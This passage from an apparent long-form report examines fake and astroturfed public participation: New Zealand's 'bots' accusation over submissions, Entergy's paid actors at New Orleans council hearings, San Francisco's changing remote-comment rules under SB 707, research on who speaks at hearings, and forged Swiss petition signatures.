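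Checking email addresses is a fairly weak test, but simple arithmetic also rules out the minister's figure. If 99.5% of the submissions had been fake, only about 114 would have been genuine. According to the Ministry for Regulation's *Summary of Submissions* (2025), 481 came from groups rather than individuals, with 367 from organisations, including local councils and law firms, and 114 from iwi and hapū (Māori tribes and subtribes). Staff had confirmed by hand which emailed submissions belonged in these categories.

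The ministry had also removed duplicates, merged submissions from people who had both emailed and filled in the form, and counted a submission with several signatures as one. It used a language model to sort the comments by position, and staff adjusted the model until its sorting closely matched their own judgements on a sample.

The ministry listed examples of templates from the Labour Party, a retired professor, several blogs and a Facebook page. One was a list of 100 sentences arguing that the bill breached the Treaty. Choosing any five gives about 75 million possible combinations, so two supporters using the list would almost never send identical text. The list uses American spellings such as "honor" and repeats the same few points, which suggests that a language model wrote it, though nobody has established this. Even if one did, submissions from real people who agreed with the sentences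 they sent were not fake.

Seymour later told RNZ that he had meant "online campaigns" that produce "non-representative samples". This is a much better argument, as Washington State's sign-ins show. Seymour's own example was New Zealand's bill to allow assisted dying, which most submissions opposed but voters approved in a referendum. The ministry also said it had not assessed whether submitters were representative of the population.

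A minister can fairly tell 20,000 real opponents that they may not speak for the country, but the minister still owes those citizens an answer to their arguments, and would owe bots none. Andrew Geddis, a law professor at the University of Otago, called the word "bots" an "incredibly dismissive" way to refer to people who had taken the time to engage.

Seymour's view of large numbers of submissions also seems to have depended on the bill. In January he had called the record response to his Treaty bill "very encouraging" and said it proved the country needed the debate.

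### Why the accusation works

Large volume, repeated wording and a rush before the deadline are typical of fake floods, but also of ordinary campaigns. In RNZ's *The David Seymour 'bots' debate* (2025), Wilson said thousands of similar submissions had been arriving "for many, many years", once as photocopied forms. His staff group identical ones and tell MPs how many came in, which saves reading time without calling any submission fake. The article also reports support for submission tools on the right. Jordan Williams of the Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group for lower taxes, said that treating similar submissions as identical was "actually undemocratic".

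Duncan Webb, a Labour MP on the committee for the Treaty bill, said that many submissions repeat each other, and then one "changes the way you think". An official who dismisses them all as synthetic would miss that one.

The accusation is easy to make, and an individual commenter can hardly disprove it. An agency could do so by calling back a sample of commenters. The ministry, for example, could have drawn 20 submissions at random and telephoned the people named. If 99.5% of submissions were fake, as the minister claimed, the chance of even two people confirming that they had written would be about one in 220. Two confirmations would therefore have been enough to reject the minister's figure, whatever happened on the other 18 calls. This is far easier than estimating the true share of fakes, which the air regulator in Southern California tried and failed to do. Callbacks protect honest commenters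 best if the agency makes them routinely, before anybody has a reason to dispute the result.

There is no sign that the bot claim affected whether the bill passed. The ministry counted every submission, and the coalition had the votes. The bill drew 159,000 more submissions at select committee, with 156,882 opposed and 1,191 in support, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Select committee backs contentious Regulatory Standards Bill despite overwhelming opposition* (2025). By then Seymour was complaining instead that most submitters had merely clicked on false statements from Greenpeace. Parliament passed the bill in November 2025, and Newstalk ZB's *Seymour blames extreme opposition to Regulatory Standards Bill* (2025) reports his claim that a few groups had hijacked the process.

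His opponents also misused the numbers by treating the submissions as a poll. Webb told Parliament that it was hard to find a bill "which fewer people are in favour of", citing the 0.7% of submitters who had supported it.

### Would hearings have served them?

Speaking at a hearing would have shown that commenters were not bots. Both bills had hearings, but the hearings had room for few speakers.

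| | Treaty Principles Bill | Regulatory Standards Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Written submissions | about 307,000 | 159,000 |
| Share opposed | 90% | 98.7% |
| Hours of hearings | about 80 | 30 |
| People or groups heard | 529 | 208 |
| Average time each | 9 minutes | under 9 minutes |
| Written submissions per speaker | 580 | 764 |

The committee on the Treaty bill would have had to sit for about 2,400 hours, or 300 eight-hour days, to give all 16,000 people who asked to speak the same nine minutes. Time is limited at every hearing, including those in San Francisco, and the committee on the Regulatory Standards Bill allowed only 30 hours. Individuals got five minutes and groups ten, according to RNZ's *Where next for Regulatory Standards Bill?* Seymour defended the 30 hours as enough to hear "all valid views", while Webb called it "derisory".

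MPs also helped choose who spoke. The Spinoff's *Regulatory Standards Bill hearing, day three* reports that Cameron Brewer, a National Party MP, told one speaker's group he had nominated it "purely out of intrigue". Nominations make it very hard for outsiders to pack a hearing, but they let politicians choose their critics. Drawing names by lot from the 16,000 would have been fairer, and 529 speakers drawn that way would have shown what the 16,000 thought to within about four percentage points, though not what the country thought.

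Turning up did not guarantee a face-to-face meeting either. The Spinoff's *Regulatory Standards Bill hearing, day four* noted that no MP set foot in the hearing room in four days.

Hearings can still bring out facts, but the written submissions also contained many. Officials found 1,317 submissions on the Regulatory Standards Bill that contained detail or unique arguments, according to Riddell's information request, *Submitters ro Regulatory Standards Bill*. That is under 1% of the total, but more than six times the number of people who spoke to the committee. If the committee had relied on hearings alone, it would have missed most of these submissions.

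In Japan, moving to hearings could have been worse for the people who sent comments. A government employee who opposes the energy plan can write anonymously but cannot speak anonymously in front of officials. Hearings also would not have addressed CNIC's main complaint, which was about timing. It wanted the public involved in the early and middle stages, while a ministry is still deciding what to propose. Hearings held at the stage when the soil comments arrived would probably have changed as little as the 207,000 forms did.

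## Paid actors at a New Orleans council hearing

Speaking at a hearing proves that a commenter is real, but not that they believe what they say. In 2017 and 2018, contractors for the power company Entergy New Orleans paid people, some of them professional actors, to support a new gas plant at public meetings of the New Orleans City Council. The council regulates the company and wanted to find out how much support the plant had.

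### How to hire a crowd

Entergy first applied to build the plant in 2016, saying the city would need more power. New forecasts undermined that argument, so the company withdrew its application and applied again in July 2017, saying the plant would protect the city if transmission lines failed. Opponents replied that better lines would protect it for a fraction of the plant's $210 million cost. Entergy's staff looked for supporters, but one manager later admitted that "most people didn't want to come".

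Entergy hired the Hawthorn Group, a public relations firm in Virginia, which hired Crowds on Demand, a Los Angeles company that supplies people for protests and government meetings. The Lens, a nonprofit New Orleans newsroom, reported in *Documents show Entergy, PR firm knew more about astroturfing campaign* that Hawthorn told Crowds on Demand not to reveal the client. Hawthorn's emails to Entergy mentioned only "a very good grassroots organizer".

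According to The Lens' *Actors were paid to support Entergy’s power plant*, two recruiters then advertised on Facebook for a job of about three hours. Seat-fillers got $60 to wear an orange T-shirt and clap when somebody criticised wind and solar power. Speakers got $200, but first had to send in a video of a persuasive speech on any topic. Successful applicants picked their favourites from more than 30 talking points, and a recruiter turned their choices into a script.

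One speaker, Johnny Rock, had appeared in films with Jim Carrey. He told the council he had decided to stay and help the city thrive again. Wendland reported in *New Orleans pressured to reconsider permit for power plant* (2018) that Rock received $200 to read the speech.

The recruits signed non-disclosure agreements and collected their cash afterwards at a nearby Dave & Buster's, a restaurant and arcade chain. The organisers had also promised pizza, but gave everyone an extra $20 instead.

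### Seven months to prove it

Danil Faust, then a candidate for the state legislature, arrived at the hearing on 16 October 2017 and found the room full. When he finally got in, he saw a friend, Keith Keough, wearing an orange shirt and holding a finger to his lips. Keough later told him about the payments, and Faust posted the story on Twitter on 22 October.

Entergy's communications manager forwarded the posts to Hawthorn, but the emails don't show her asking whether the posts were true. Entergy then ordered a second crowd for 21 February 2018, when the council's utility committee backed the plant four to one. The full council approved it six to one on 8 March.

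The Lens published its story in early May, with accounts from three actors and copies of the recruiters' messages. Entergy had denied paying anyone. Days later, in its *Report of Investigation* (2018), the company accepted that people had received money but said Hawthorn had used the subcontractor without Entergy's knowledge, in breach of contract.

The council hired a law firm and a retired judge to investigate, with power to demand documents and testimony. The Lens' *Entergy investigators* reports that they concluded in October 2018 that Entergy "knew or should have known" about the paid actors. Two weeks before the first hearing, chief executive Charles Rice had texted the communications manager, "If Hawthorn can get more people I will pay," and added that this was "war". The texts show that Rice was paying for a crowd based on its size, but the money he meant was Hawthorn's fee. "Should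 have known" leaves open whether he knew that the people in the crowd would be paid.

### The fine and the plant

The council proposed a $5 million fine two days after the investigators reported. New Orleans City Council's *Council Announces $5M Fine and Penalty Procedure for Entergy* (2018) calls it the largest penalty the council had ever imposed. Members approved the fine unanimously in February 2019. The same vote cancelled proposals to withdraw the plant's approval and restart the hearings, according to The Lens' *Entergy fined $5 million, can move forward with new power plant* (2019).

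Environmental and community groups had already sued because residents were locked out of the meetings. A trial judge voided the approval in June 2019, but the Louisiana Fourth Circuit Court of Appeal restored it in February 2020 in *Deep South Center for Environmental Justice*. The appeal court agreed that the February committee meeting had broken the state's open meetings law, but the committee was only advisory, and the court found nothing unlawful about the March meeting where the full council made the decision. Entergy built the plant and used it to help restore power after Hurricane Ida in 2021.

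The hired crowd probably did not decide the outcome. One recruiter told an actor that the council already supported the plant and that the job was "mostly just to show them that the citizens don't have a problem with it". Nobody hired a crowd for the final vote in March. Entergy itself estimated that 100 to 200 of the 250 people there opposed the plant, but the council approved it.

Under city law, the council also cannot use statements from the general public at such a hearing as the legal basis for its decision in a contested case. Entergy cited this rule in its defence, much as federal agencies point out that rulemaking is not a vote. Yet an Entergy vice president told the investigators that public support was "an integral component" of winning approval. Like the broadband companies in 2017, Entergy paid for a show of public support that would make a favourable decision easier to defend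 politically.

### $520 a head

Entergy's contracts specified how many people Hawthorn had to supply, and The Lens' *Documents detail price, logistics behind the campaign to pay actors* (2018) gives the bills, so readers can calculate a price per person.

| | October 2017 | February 2018 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People ordered | 75 | 30 | 105 |
| Speakers among them | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Hawthorn's bill | $32,142 | $22,478 | $54,620 |
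| Bill per person | $429 | $749 | $520 |
| Pay at $60 a seat and $200 a speech | $5,900 | $3,200 | $9,100 |

The headcounts come from Entergy's report. In one story, The Lens counts the speakers as additional people, which would lower the average to $437. The October bill also included shirts for Entergy employees. Entergy paid only that bill, and Hawthorn later refunded it.

Each person hired for the hearing cost $520, about as much as 1,060 of the broadband industry's fake comments at 49 cents each. Only about a sixth of that would have gone to the crowd. An organiser who recruited people directly, without going through two firms, could have paid less than $100 a head, which is still about 200 times the price of a fake comment.

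Paid crowds are also much harder to keep secret than comments filed under names copied from a marketing list, because every hired actor can tell someone about the job. Suppose each recruit has a 1% chance of telling someone who makes it public. The chance that at least one does is 63% with 100 recruits and 26% with 30. A small crowd is therefore much safer for its sponsor, and the known cases are by definition those in which somebody talked. Edward Walker, a UCLA professor who wrote a book on the industry, estimated in 2018 that hundreds of US firms sell grassroots campaigning services, though few advertise paid crowds.

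The penalty was also heavier relative to the campaign's cost. Entergy's fine was about 92 times Hawthorn's total bill, while the six firms behind the 2017 comments paid about 1.2 times what that campaign had cost. But The Lens found no law against paying people to attend, and the council could punish Entergy because it regulates the company. A developer who hired a crowd for a zoning hearing might face only embarrassment. Entergy's fine was still less than a quarter of the $23 million profit The Lens calculated the company would make on the plant.

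### A chair is scarce

Entergy's $54,620 was enough to fill much of two rooms in New Orleans with paid actors. In 2017, the same amount would have bought about 111,000 fake comments, or about 0.5% of a docket of 22 million.

A hired person who takes a seat at a hearing can keep a resident out, which an extra fake comment can't do. The recruiters told the actors to arrive early so that no protesters could get seats. Before the February meeting, an Entergy vice president urged colleagues to get people there "ahead of the bus from NO East", the part of the city where the plant would be built. Security staff then kept 50 to 60 people out. The appeal court noted that the paid attendees stayed after speaking, and that people in the hallway could not fill in a card to ask to speak. If the 30 hired people had left, about half of those outside could have had their seats. The hired crowd was not the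 only reason people were kept out, though, because one opponent who slipped past security swore that she saw about 30 empty chairs.

A few speakers also change the count far more in a hall than online. People filled in 99 speaker cards at the October hearing: 47 for the plant, 32 against and 20 with no position. If all ten hired speakers handed in cards for the plant, they supplied two thirds of its 15-card lead. The real lead could have been smaller still, or nonexistent, if some of the seat-fillers also handed in cards.

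### Buses, shirts and scripts

Organised transport and matching shirts don't show that a crowd is fake. The opponents came on a bus. Entergy's employees and union members, most of whom seem to have been real supporters, wore the same orange shirts as the actors. Hawthorn's president welcomed this, writing that it would "lessen the questions about 'who are these people?'"

A script is also a poor test, since campaign groups routinely hand out talking points. Entergy went further by writing speeches for types of people and looking for somebody to deliver them. One speech was for "a single mother of three" who wasn't worried about her bill. A mother of three who agreed with every word could have read it honestly, but the council would still have been wrong to think she had come forward on her own.

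Payment is a better test, but lawyers, lobbyists and union officials all get paid to speak at hearings. People accept this because they know whom these speakers work for. The head of Crowds on Demand defended his company by saying that payment only makes sure supporters show up and stay on message. But his recruiters advertised a paid "gig", and Keough thought he was going to shoot a commercial. He told The Lens that he wasn't political and needed money for a hotel room.

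The clearest distinction is between paying for an opinion and paying only for travel to the hearing. A $200 fee for a speech supporting the plant gives a resident a reason to change sides, which a free bus ride does not. If the fee is hidden, the council can't take it into account. Some cases remain difficult, such as an employee whose boss gives them the afternoon off to attend, or a charity that receives donations from the company. Entergy, for example, wrote to groups it had funded, reminding them of its generosity and asking for help.

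### Disclosure, oaths and proof of address

Within weeks of the exposé, the council changed its speaker cards. *City Council Revises Public Comment Cards* (New Orleans City Council, 2018) describes a check-box for anyone compensated for speaking or attending, and a signature line affirming that the speaker's statements are true. People who tick the box can still speak.

The council defined compensation to include meals, a day off work and rides. Civil rights advocates objected, according to The Lens' *After astroturfing campaign, speakers at council meetings must disclose any compensation* (2018). A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union of Louisiana said that rides were a traditional way to help people comment, and warned that disclosure rules could discourage speech. The council president agreed that getting a ride to City Hall is different from being paid to perform, but a single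 check-box records both the same way. It would be better to ask who is paying and for what, and to leave out rides and meals. Speakers should still disclose a day off, because that would reveal employees whose company had sent them.

Disclosure has two other weaknesses. An actor who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may leave the box empty, and the council's announcement mentions no penalty for this. Only people who want to speak fill out the card, and 85 of the 105 people Entergy ordered were there to fill seats.

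A sworn statement would make lying riskier, especially about facts such as whether a speaker is being paid or has three children. It would do little to stop people from faking opinions, since nobody could prove that Johnny Rock was not "for the power plant". It would also frighten off some honest people, such as a resident who isn't sure when the last power cut happened. Requiring an oath only for the question about payment would avoid most of these problems.

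Requiring proof of address would not have helped in New Orleans, because speakers already had to give their name and address, and many of the actors worked in the local film industry. A document check would catch crowds from out of town, but it would also shut out lodgers, people without a fixed home and people who work in the city but live elsewhere.

Officials who tighten the rules also have to convince people that they aren't trying to avoid criticism. In November 2026, residents of Paulding County, Georgia, packed a meeting to oppose a proposed cap on public comments, and the county rejected it. WSB-TV's *‘Trying to shut people up’* (2026) reports that several residents believed the proposal was a response to their complaints about data centres.

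The city's lawyers argued in the appeal that a council can't be expected to find out why people attend its meetings. It doesn't need to if it stops favoring whoever fills the room first. At the March meeting, the New Orleans council let people in the hallway fill in cards, and everyone who waited eventually got in and could speak. This took several hours but required no check on anyone's identity or motives.

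Members can also ask speakers whether anyone is paying them, as long as they ask both sides. Hawthorn's president feared this question and told Crowds on Demand that the speakers should "avoid saying 'no'" and practise their answers. Entergy had heard the rumour about payments three times by the March vote, and its staff had talking points ready in case council members raised it. Afterwards, Hawthorn's president wrote to Entergy, "Sounds like they didn't ask the questions."

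## San Francisco's return to in-person comment

Unlike the New Orleans council, which had always held its hearings in person, San Francisco took public comment by telephone for more than three years. In October 2023 its Board of Supervisors, which acts as both city council and county government, limited telephone comment to people with disabilities. Racist and antisemitic abuse by callers prompted the change, and AI played no part. The case is still the closest record of an actual fallback, because elected officials stopped trusting a remote channel, voted to close it and told people to come to City Hall instead.

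### Three callers

The Board began taking calls in March 2020, when the pandemic began. Early in 2023, Supervisor Rafael Mandelman tried to end the practice because it made meetings very long. According to 48 Hills (2023), a local news site, he and several colleagues said that callers who might not live in the city had hijacked some hearings by repeating the same talking points for hours.

A coalition of more than 100 organisations opposed San Francisco's proposal to end remote public comment, which was a response to a flood of comments. Most speakers at the committee hearing phoned in. SFist's *Supervisors May End Remote Public Comment For People Who Want To Complain* (2023) counted 38 of them over two hours, while 48 Hills put the number close to 100. The proposal failed, and in April the Board wrote the option to comment remotely into its rules.

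On 26 September 2023, three anonymous callers used their public comment time to insult Jews and Black people. Board president Aaron Peskin, who said he had fought for unlimited remote comment, announced that he would now change the rules. CBS News' *SF Supervisor Peskin proposes ending remote public comments following hate speech* reported that Sonoma County's board, north of the city, had already gone back to in-person and emailed comment after similar calls that month. San Francisco's Board voted eight to three for a similar change on 17 October, three weeks after the calls it received. Months of complaints about long meetings had not led it to change the rule. Two of the supervisors who had defended remote comment in February, Connie Chan and Matt Dorsey, voted to end it.

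The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Amending the Rules of Order* (2023) keeps remote comment for people with disabilities "to the extent required by law". KTVU's *After rash of antisemitic remarks, San Francisco supes limit remote public comment* reported that seniors could also still call in, but the new rule doesn't mention them.

The three who voted against, Dean Preston, Joel Engardio and Myrna Melgar, wanted alternatives such as a broadcast delay for calls. A delay would let a clerk cut off a slur before it aired, but someone would have to decide on each call what counts as abuse. An official in nearby Walnut Creek, which also ended phone comment, said the First Amendment limits a city's control over hateful callers. Closing the line to nearly everyone avoids those decisions, but it also stops callers who did nothing wrong from commenting by phone.

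Supervisor Shamann Walton gave a second reason, saying, "I don't want to represent people from Florida or Texas." Requiring people to attend is a crude way to exclude out-of-state speakers, since nobody checks where they live, but few people will travel from another state to speak for two minutes.

Emeryville, a small city across the bay, kept its phone line. At one meeting in March 2024, every remote commenter was a racist troll, according to SFist's *Racist Zoom-Bombs at Emeryville City Council Meeting Test Remote Public Comment Policies* (2024). The same article noted that racists had also appeared in person in some cities without remote comment, so meeting in person reduces abuse but does not end it.

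These cities ended only remote spoken comment. Walnut Creek still accepted written comments until two hours before a meeting, and San Francisco's agenda packets still include letters from the public. The same fallback would have done little against the 20,000 emails in Southern California, because email would have stayed open.

### Did fewer people speak?

There seems to be no published count of speakers before and after San Francisco returned to in-person comment. The best evidence comes from *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (Martin and Venugopal, 2026), which is based on transcripts of more than 25,000 council meetings from 2015 to 2024 in 115 Californian cities, including San Francisco. Of the 96 cities that offered live remote comment during the pandemic, 61 later ended it, more than half of them before 2023. City clerks often gave mundane reasons, such as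 an expired software contract.

Because cities closed their lines on different dates, Martin and Venugopal could compare each city that had closed its line with cities that had not yet done so, which removes the effect of changes common to every city. Closing the line cut the number of public speakers by 1.8 per meeting, or by 2.4 after adjusting for agenda topics. The average before the pandemic was about 16.

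Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about 5.5 fewer speakers to 1.8 more. Remote comment might therefore have brought in a third of the speakers, or only people who would have come anyway.

The mix of speakers did not clearly change overall either, but the average may hide opposite changes in different cities. In cities where speakers had been older, their average age fell by 3.6 years when the phone line closed, perhaps because frail people could no longer take part. In cities with younger speakers, it rose by 5.9 years, perhaps because people with jobs dropped out. Only the first result is clearly more than chance. The number of speakers fell by 5.7 in the whiter half of the cities and hardly changed in the rest, but that difference is also only suggestive.

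### Who comes to a hearing

The standard study of who speaks at local hearings is *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019). Massachusetts requires detailed minutes of public meetings, and most towns around Boston record each speaker's name and address. The researchers collected planning and zoning board minutes from 97 cities and towns for 2015 to 2017, and kept only those for hearings on projects of more than one home. They matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to the state's voter file, which gives age, sex and voting history.

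Martin and Venugopal did something similar on a larger scale, matching more than 100,000 speakers at Californian council meetings.

| | Massachusetts speakers | Other voters there | California speakers | Other voters there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Women | 43% | 51% | 48% | 53% |
| White, not Hispanic | not measured | not measured | 62% | 46% |
| Homeowners | 78% | 61% | 74% | 70% |

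The Massachusetts homeowner figures come from one town, Arlington, where the researchers looked up 85 speakers in property records and compared them with all residents. The estimate of the racial gap in California is probably a little too high, since the matching worked worst for names of African origin.

Repeat speakers make the skew worse. About a quarter of the Californian speakers spoke at more than one meeting, and they accounted for 62% of all appearances.

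The speakers' opinions were also unrepresentative of voters in their towns. In Massachusetts, 63% of comments opposed the proposed housing and about 15% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in the same towns voted to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable housing. Even in Cambridge, where 80% voted to keep the law, only 40% of comments supported the proposed housing.

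This comparison is a bit unfair to the speakers, because someone can support affordable housing and still have a sound objection to one building. Almost 15% of the opposing comments mentioned flooding, and many named specific basements or streets that already flooded.

Balancing the room by age and sex would not have fixed this, because neither predicted opposition to new housing among those who spoke. The more likely cause is that a new building affects its neighbours far more than the people who might live in it. State law also requires towns to mail hearing notices to nearby owners, who have the most to lose.

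Einstein, Palmer and Glick, with Luisa Godinez Puig, later asked whether meeting online had changed any of this. The Living Library's *Still Muted* reports that online speakers were just as unrepresentative and just as opposed to housing as in-person ones. The pandemic may have distorted that result, but the Californian study found no clear change in the mix of speakers when cities returned to in-person comment. Returning to in-person comment therefore probably doesn't make an agency's speakers much less representative, mainly because they were so unrepresentative already.

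### Who can't come

The averages reveal little about individuals who cannot get to a hearing. San Francisco's Board meets on Tuesdays at 2 p.m., and the committee hearing on remote comment was at 10 a.m. on a Monday. Action Network's *Keep Public Comment Accessible* (2023), a petition by local campaigners, lists those who had benefited from calling in, including people with daytime jobs, parents and carers, disabled people and people especially at risk from COVID. Jessica Lehman, who ran the group Senior and Disability Action, came to City Hall to defend the phone line. She said attending is "a burden for disabled people, and it's a risk".

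The disability exception helps some people who have trouble attending in person, but a daytime job or a toddler doesn't qualify anyone for it. Disabled people who could once simply dial in must now show that they are eligible for an exception.

Distance matters less in San Francisco, which is only about seven miles across, than it would in Washington State. Language is a barrier whether people comment in person or by phone. The Board currently gives speakers two minutes each and doubles that for anyone using an interpreter, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Full Board Meeting* (2026). This is fair, but each speaker with an interpreter uses as much time as two others.

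### Two minutes each

At two minutes each, 240 people can testify in an eight-hour day. Hearing the roughly 120,000 people who signed in on Washington's income tax would take 500 such days, or about two working years.

Actual hearings are slower, since people walk to the microphone and officials interrupt. If SFist's count is right, the 38 speakers in February 2023 took just over three minutes each. At that pace, about 150 people could speak in a day, and Washington's queue would take more than three years to clear.

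Few councils set aside close to a full day for public comment. Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, used software to tell officials' voices from the public's in recordings of 1,565 meetings in five cities in California, Massachusetts and New Jersey. Members of the public got a median of 10% of the speaking time, which leaves room for about four speakers in a typical 76-minute meeting. The software misclassified about one speaker in eight, and all five cities are urban or suburban, but only a very large error in the 10% figure would change the conclusion. Public participation fell during the pandemic and had not recovered by 2023.

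Officials can hear more people by splitting up, as New Zealand's MPs did. If San Francisco's 11 supervisors each held a separate hearing, they could hear 120,000 people in about 45 days, though each supervisor would hear only one speaker in 11.

### Choosing who speaks

When more people want to speak than time allows, someone has to choose who speaks. Suppose a council has two hours for comment, enough for 60 speakers. A campaign has signed up 240 opponents of a plan, and 60 supporters have signed up on their own.

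| Method | Speakers against–for | People represented |
|---|---|---|
| First come | anything from 60–0 to 0–60 | 60 |
| By lot | about 48–12 | 60 |
| By side, alternating | 30–30 | 60 |
| By group, ten people to a speaker | 24–6 | 300 |

San Francisco uses a version of first come, first served, with speakers in the room going before callers. First come, first served is simple and needs no judgement by officials, but it favours people who can queue early, in practice retired people and organised groups. In New Orleans, it allowed hired actors to keep residents out of a room.

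Drawing speakers by lot removes the advantage of arriving early, and nobody can say that the chair picked favourites. The campaign still gets four fifths of the places because it holds four fifths of the tickets. If people sign up online, an organiser can also enter invented names, and a supporter in the hall can answer to whichever name comes up. To prevent this, the clerk would have to check identity documents, but only for the 60 people drawn.

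Alternating between supporters and opponents gives officials the best spread of arguments, and the even split does no harm if the council says openly that it isn't counting speakers on each side. But the system is easy to cheat, because an opponent can register as a supporter and then argue weakly for the proposal or speak against it.

At its 2025 budget hearing, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2025) let one person speak for a whole group if its members queued together and left the chamber together. In the ferry example, everyone would be represented within an hour, and officials could see how many people stood behind each speaker. At ten people per speaker, 240 slots would cover 2,400 people a day. The method favours people who already belong to an organisation, and it can lose facts. If the nurse stands silently behind a speaker, the agency may never hear about the late shift.

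For a crowd far too large to hear, a lot seems the fairest choice, with a group option for those who want it.

### The phone line returns by law

San Francisco's full Board began taking calls again on 1 July 2026, because state law required it. SB 707, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 3 October 2025, amends the Brown Act, California's open-meeting law for local government. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 707* (2025) applies to:

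- city councils and county boards serving 30,000 people or more;
- city councils of any size in counties of 600,000 or more;
- the boards of large special districts, which run services such as water or transit, if they meet tests of staff, revenue or area.

From 1 July 2026 to 1 January 2030, these bodies must let the public attend and comment by telephone or by a two-way video platform that also has a call-in number. Callers get as much time as people in the room. If the service fails, the meeting must stop until it is restored or an hour has passed. Before continuing without it, members must vote that they tried in good faith to fix it and that doing so serves the public better than waiting. The law exempts emergencies, site inspections and a few other kinds of meeting.

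The law contains no exemption for a flood of comments, so a council it covers can't switch to in-person-only comment as San Francisco did in 2023. It can remove a caller who disrupts the meeting, after a warning, which would have dealt with the three callers of September 2023. But a polite caller who gives a false name and reads someone else's script doesn't disrupt the meeting. Software can now hold a telephone conversation, so a council could in principle face hundreds of callers like this, though no such case seems to have come up in California yet.

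Councils can still limit comment time. According to the California State Association of Counties' *SB 707 (Durazo)* (2025), a county board may limit remote comment per speaker and per item if the same limits apply to people in the room. If a council capped total comment time and heard in-person speakers first, callers could be left with only the remaining time. It is unclear whether a court would accept this as equal access.

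The law also leaves out committees, where most San Francisco bills get their only chance for public comment. On 30 June, the Board voted 11 to 0 to restore calls only at full Board meetings (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Rules of Order*, 2026). People at home can now phone in about an appeal or a general grievance, but must usually still go to City Hall to testify on a bill.

SB 707 gives people a second chance to speak, before the full body, on budgets, taxes, police oversight and several other subjects, even if a committee has already heard them. A city is exempt if it forbids its committees to cap total comment time, and the same motion did so. San Francisco's committees therefore cannot cap the total time for in-person comment, and the full Board avoids a second round that would have been open to callers.

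The exemptions can look arbitrary. In July 2026, San Francisco's transportation authority received a letter from a resident who pointed out that its board consists of the city's 11 supervisors (SFCTA, 2026). They must take comments by phone when they meet as supervisors, but not when they meet as the authority's commissioners, because the authority has fewer than 200 employees.

San José, which had required people to comment in person since February 2024, also moved to restore remote comment that summer. Local News Matters' *San Jose moves to bring back virtual public comment with new safeguards* (2026) reported that the change would cover only the city council for now, although some leaders wanted to let boards and commissions opt in. The requirement expires in 2030, and unless the legislature extends it, both cities could then end remote comment again.

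## Swiss petition signatures and their forgery

Swiss officials check the name and residence of everyone who signs a petition for a national vote, whereas San Francisco checked neither for its speakers. They accept these signatures only on paper, which long seemed safe, but in September 2024 newspapers reported that paid collectors had allegedly forged thousands of them.

Two kinds of petition lead to a vote. A popular initiative proposes a change to the constitution and needs 100,000 valid signatures within 18 months. A referendum challenges a law that Parliament has passed and needs 50,000 within 100 days. Switzerland has about 5.6 million voters, so an initiative needs signatures from fewer than 2% of them.

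### How a commune checks a signature

The Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzlei), the government's staff office, oversees the process, and its *Eidg. Volksbegehren* describes each step. Signers write their full name by hand, give their address and date of birth, and sign. Each sheet covers one municipality, and the petition committee sends it there. A clerk checks every entry against the electoral roll, records who has signed and marks each invalid entry with a code letter. The municipality returns the sheets to the committee, which submits them all to the Chancellery for checking and counting.

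| Entry on the sheet | What the clerk finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An invented person | No such name on the roll | Rejected |
| A foreign resident or a minor | Not on the roll | Rejected |
| The same voter twice | Name already marked | One entry counts |
| Several names in one handwriting | Matching script | Rejected, except one if its owner probably wrote it |
| A real voter with a guessed date of birth | Wrong date | Rejected |
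| A real voter with the right details, in a fresh handwriting | Nothing unusual | Counted |

The roll holds no sample signatures, so a careful forger can pass the check. The main obstacle is the date of birth, because someone with only a name and address would have to guess it from more than 20,000 possible dates. But many marketing lists include dates of birth, and each genuine entry on one petition gives a collector everything needed to forge an entry on another.

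Checking for duplicates is of limited help. If under 2% of voters have really signed and a forger copies the details of randomly chosen voters, fewer than one forged entry in 50 will duplicate a real one.

The Bundeskanzlei's *Stimmrechtsbescheinigung* (2026), the official guide for communes, lists signs of forgery, such as clusters of wrong birth dates, misspelt names, or voters who have died or moved away. It suggests that a clerk in doubt ask the person named whether they signed, but only in clear cases, so a forgery without such errors would rarely lead a clerk to ask.

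An entry can be rejected without being forged, for example when someone signs a sheet meant for another commune or forgets having already signed. Nobody knows the national rejection rate, because the Chancellery publishes figures only for the entries it rejects itself and has no data on those that communes reject.

### Paid collectors

Committees often hire firms to collect signatures, at a price of up to about 7.50 francs each, according to Swiss press reports in 2024. The top price is well over 15 times what the broadband industry paid for a fake comment in 2017. Payment per signature also rewards forgery. A collector outside a railway station might persuade ten people an hour, while someone copying names from a list at home could fill in a hundred lines.

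Communes noticed suspicious sheets years before the public heard about them. The Chancellery filed a criminal complaint in 2022 and added to it several times. According to Swissinfo, the suspected cases involved about a dozen initiatives, at first mainly in French-speaking communes and later also in German-speaking ones. International IDEA (2024), an intergovernmental body that promotes democracy, reports that the association Service Citoyen also filed a complaint in June 2023, after finding irregularities in the signature lists a company had collected for it.

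The Tamedia newspaper group published its investigation in September 2024. *Signature fraud shocks Switzerland* (Rutz, 2025) describes allegations that forgers had filled in entire sheets. Later in September 2024, the Chancellery disclosed a second practice, in which some firms collected signatures that no committee had ordered and then pressed committees to take them (Swissinfo, *Swiss signatures scam*). A committee close to its deadline would find it hard to refuse.

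The Chancellery filed a second complaint on 25 September, covering 950 signatures for five initiatives (blue News' *Criminal complaint for allegedly forged signatures* (2024)). Swissinfo's *Swiss authorities file criminal complaint for false signatures* reported a third, covering about 21,000 signatures, also for five initiatives. Since early 2024 the Chancellery has also examined entries that communes rejected. The 21,000 may include some of these, so the figure doesn't show how many forgeries the communes accepted.

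Marc Wilmes, a professional signature checker, gave a much higher estimate. According to another Swissinfo report, he said that one in three signatures or identities from commercial collections had turned out to be forged. His figure covers only the sheets he saw, and committees that already had doubts were presumably the most likely to hire a checker.

### Did forged signatures count?

There is little evidence for either of two opposing claims about the forged signatures. The Swiss Times' *How the federal authorities are reacting to the signature scam* quotes Federal Chancellor Viktor Rossi as saying that "not a single signature that was declared valid" had later turned out to be forged, but Rutz treats it as settled that Switzerland held votes that should not have taken place.

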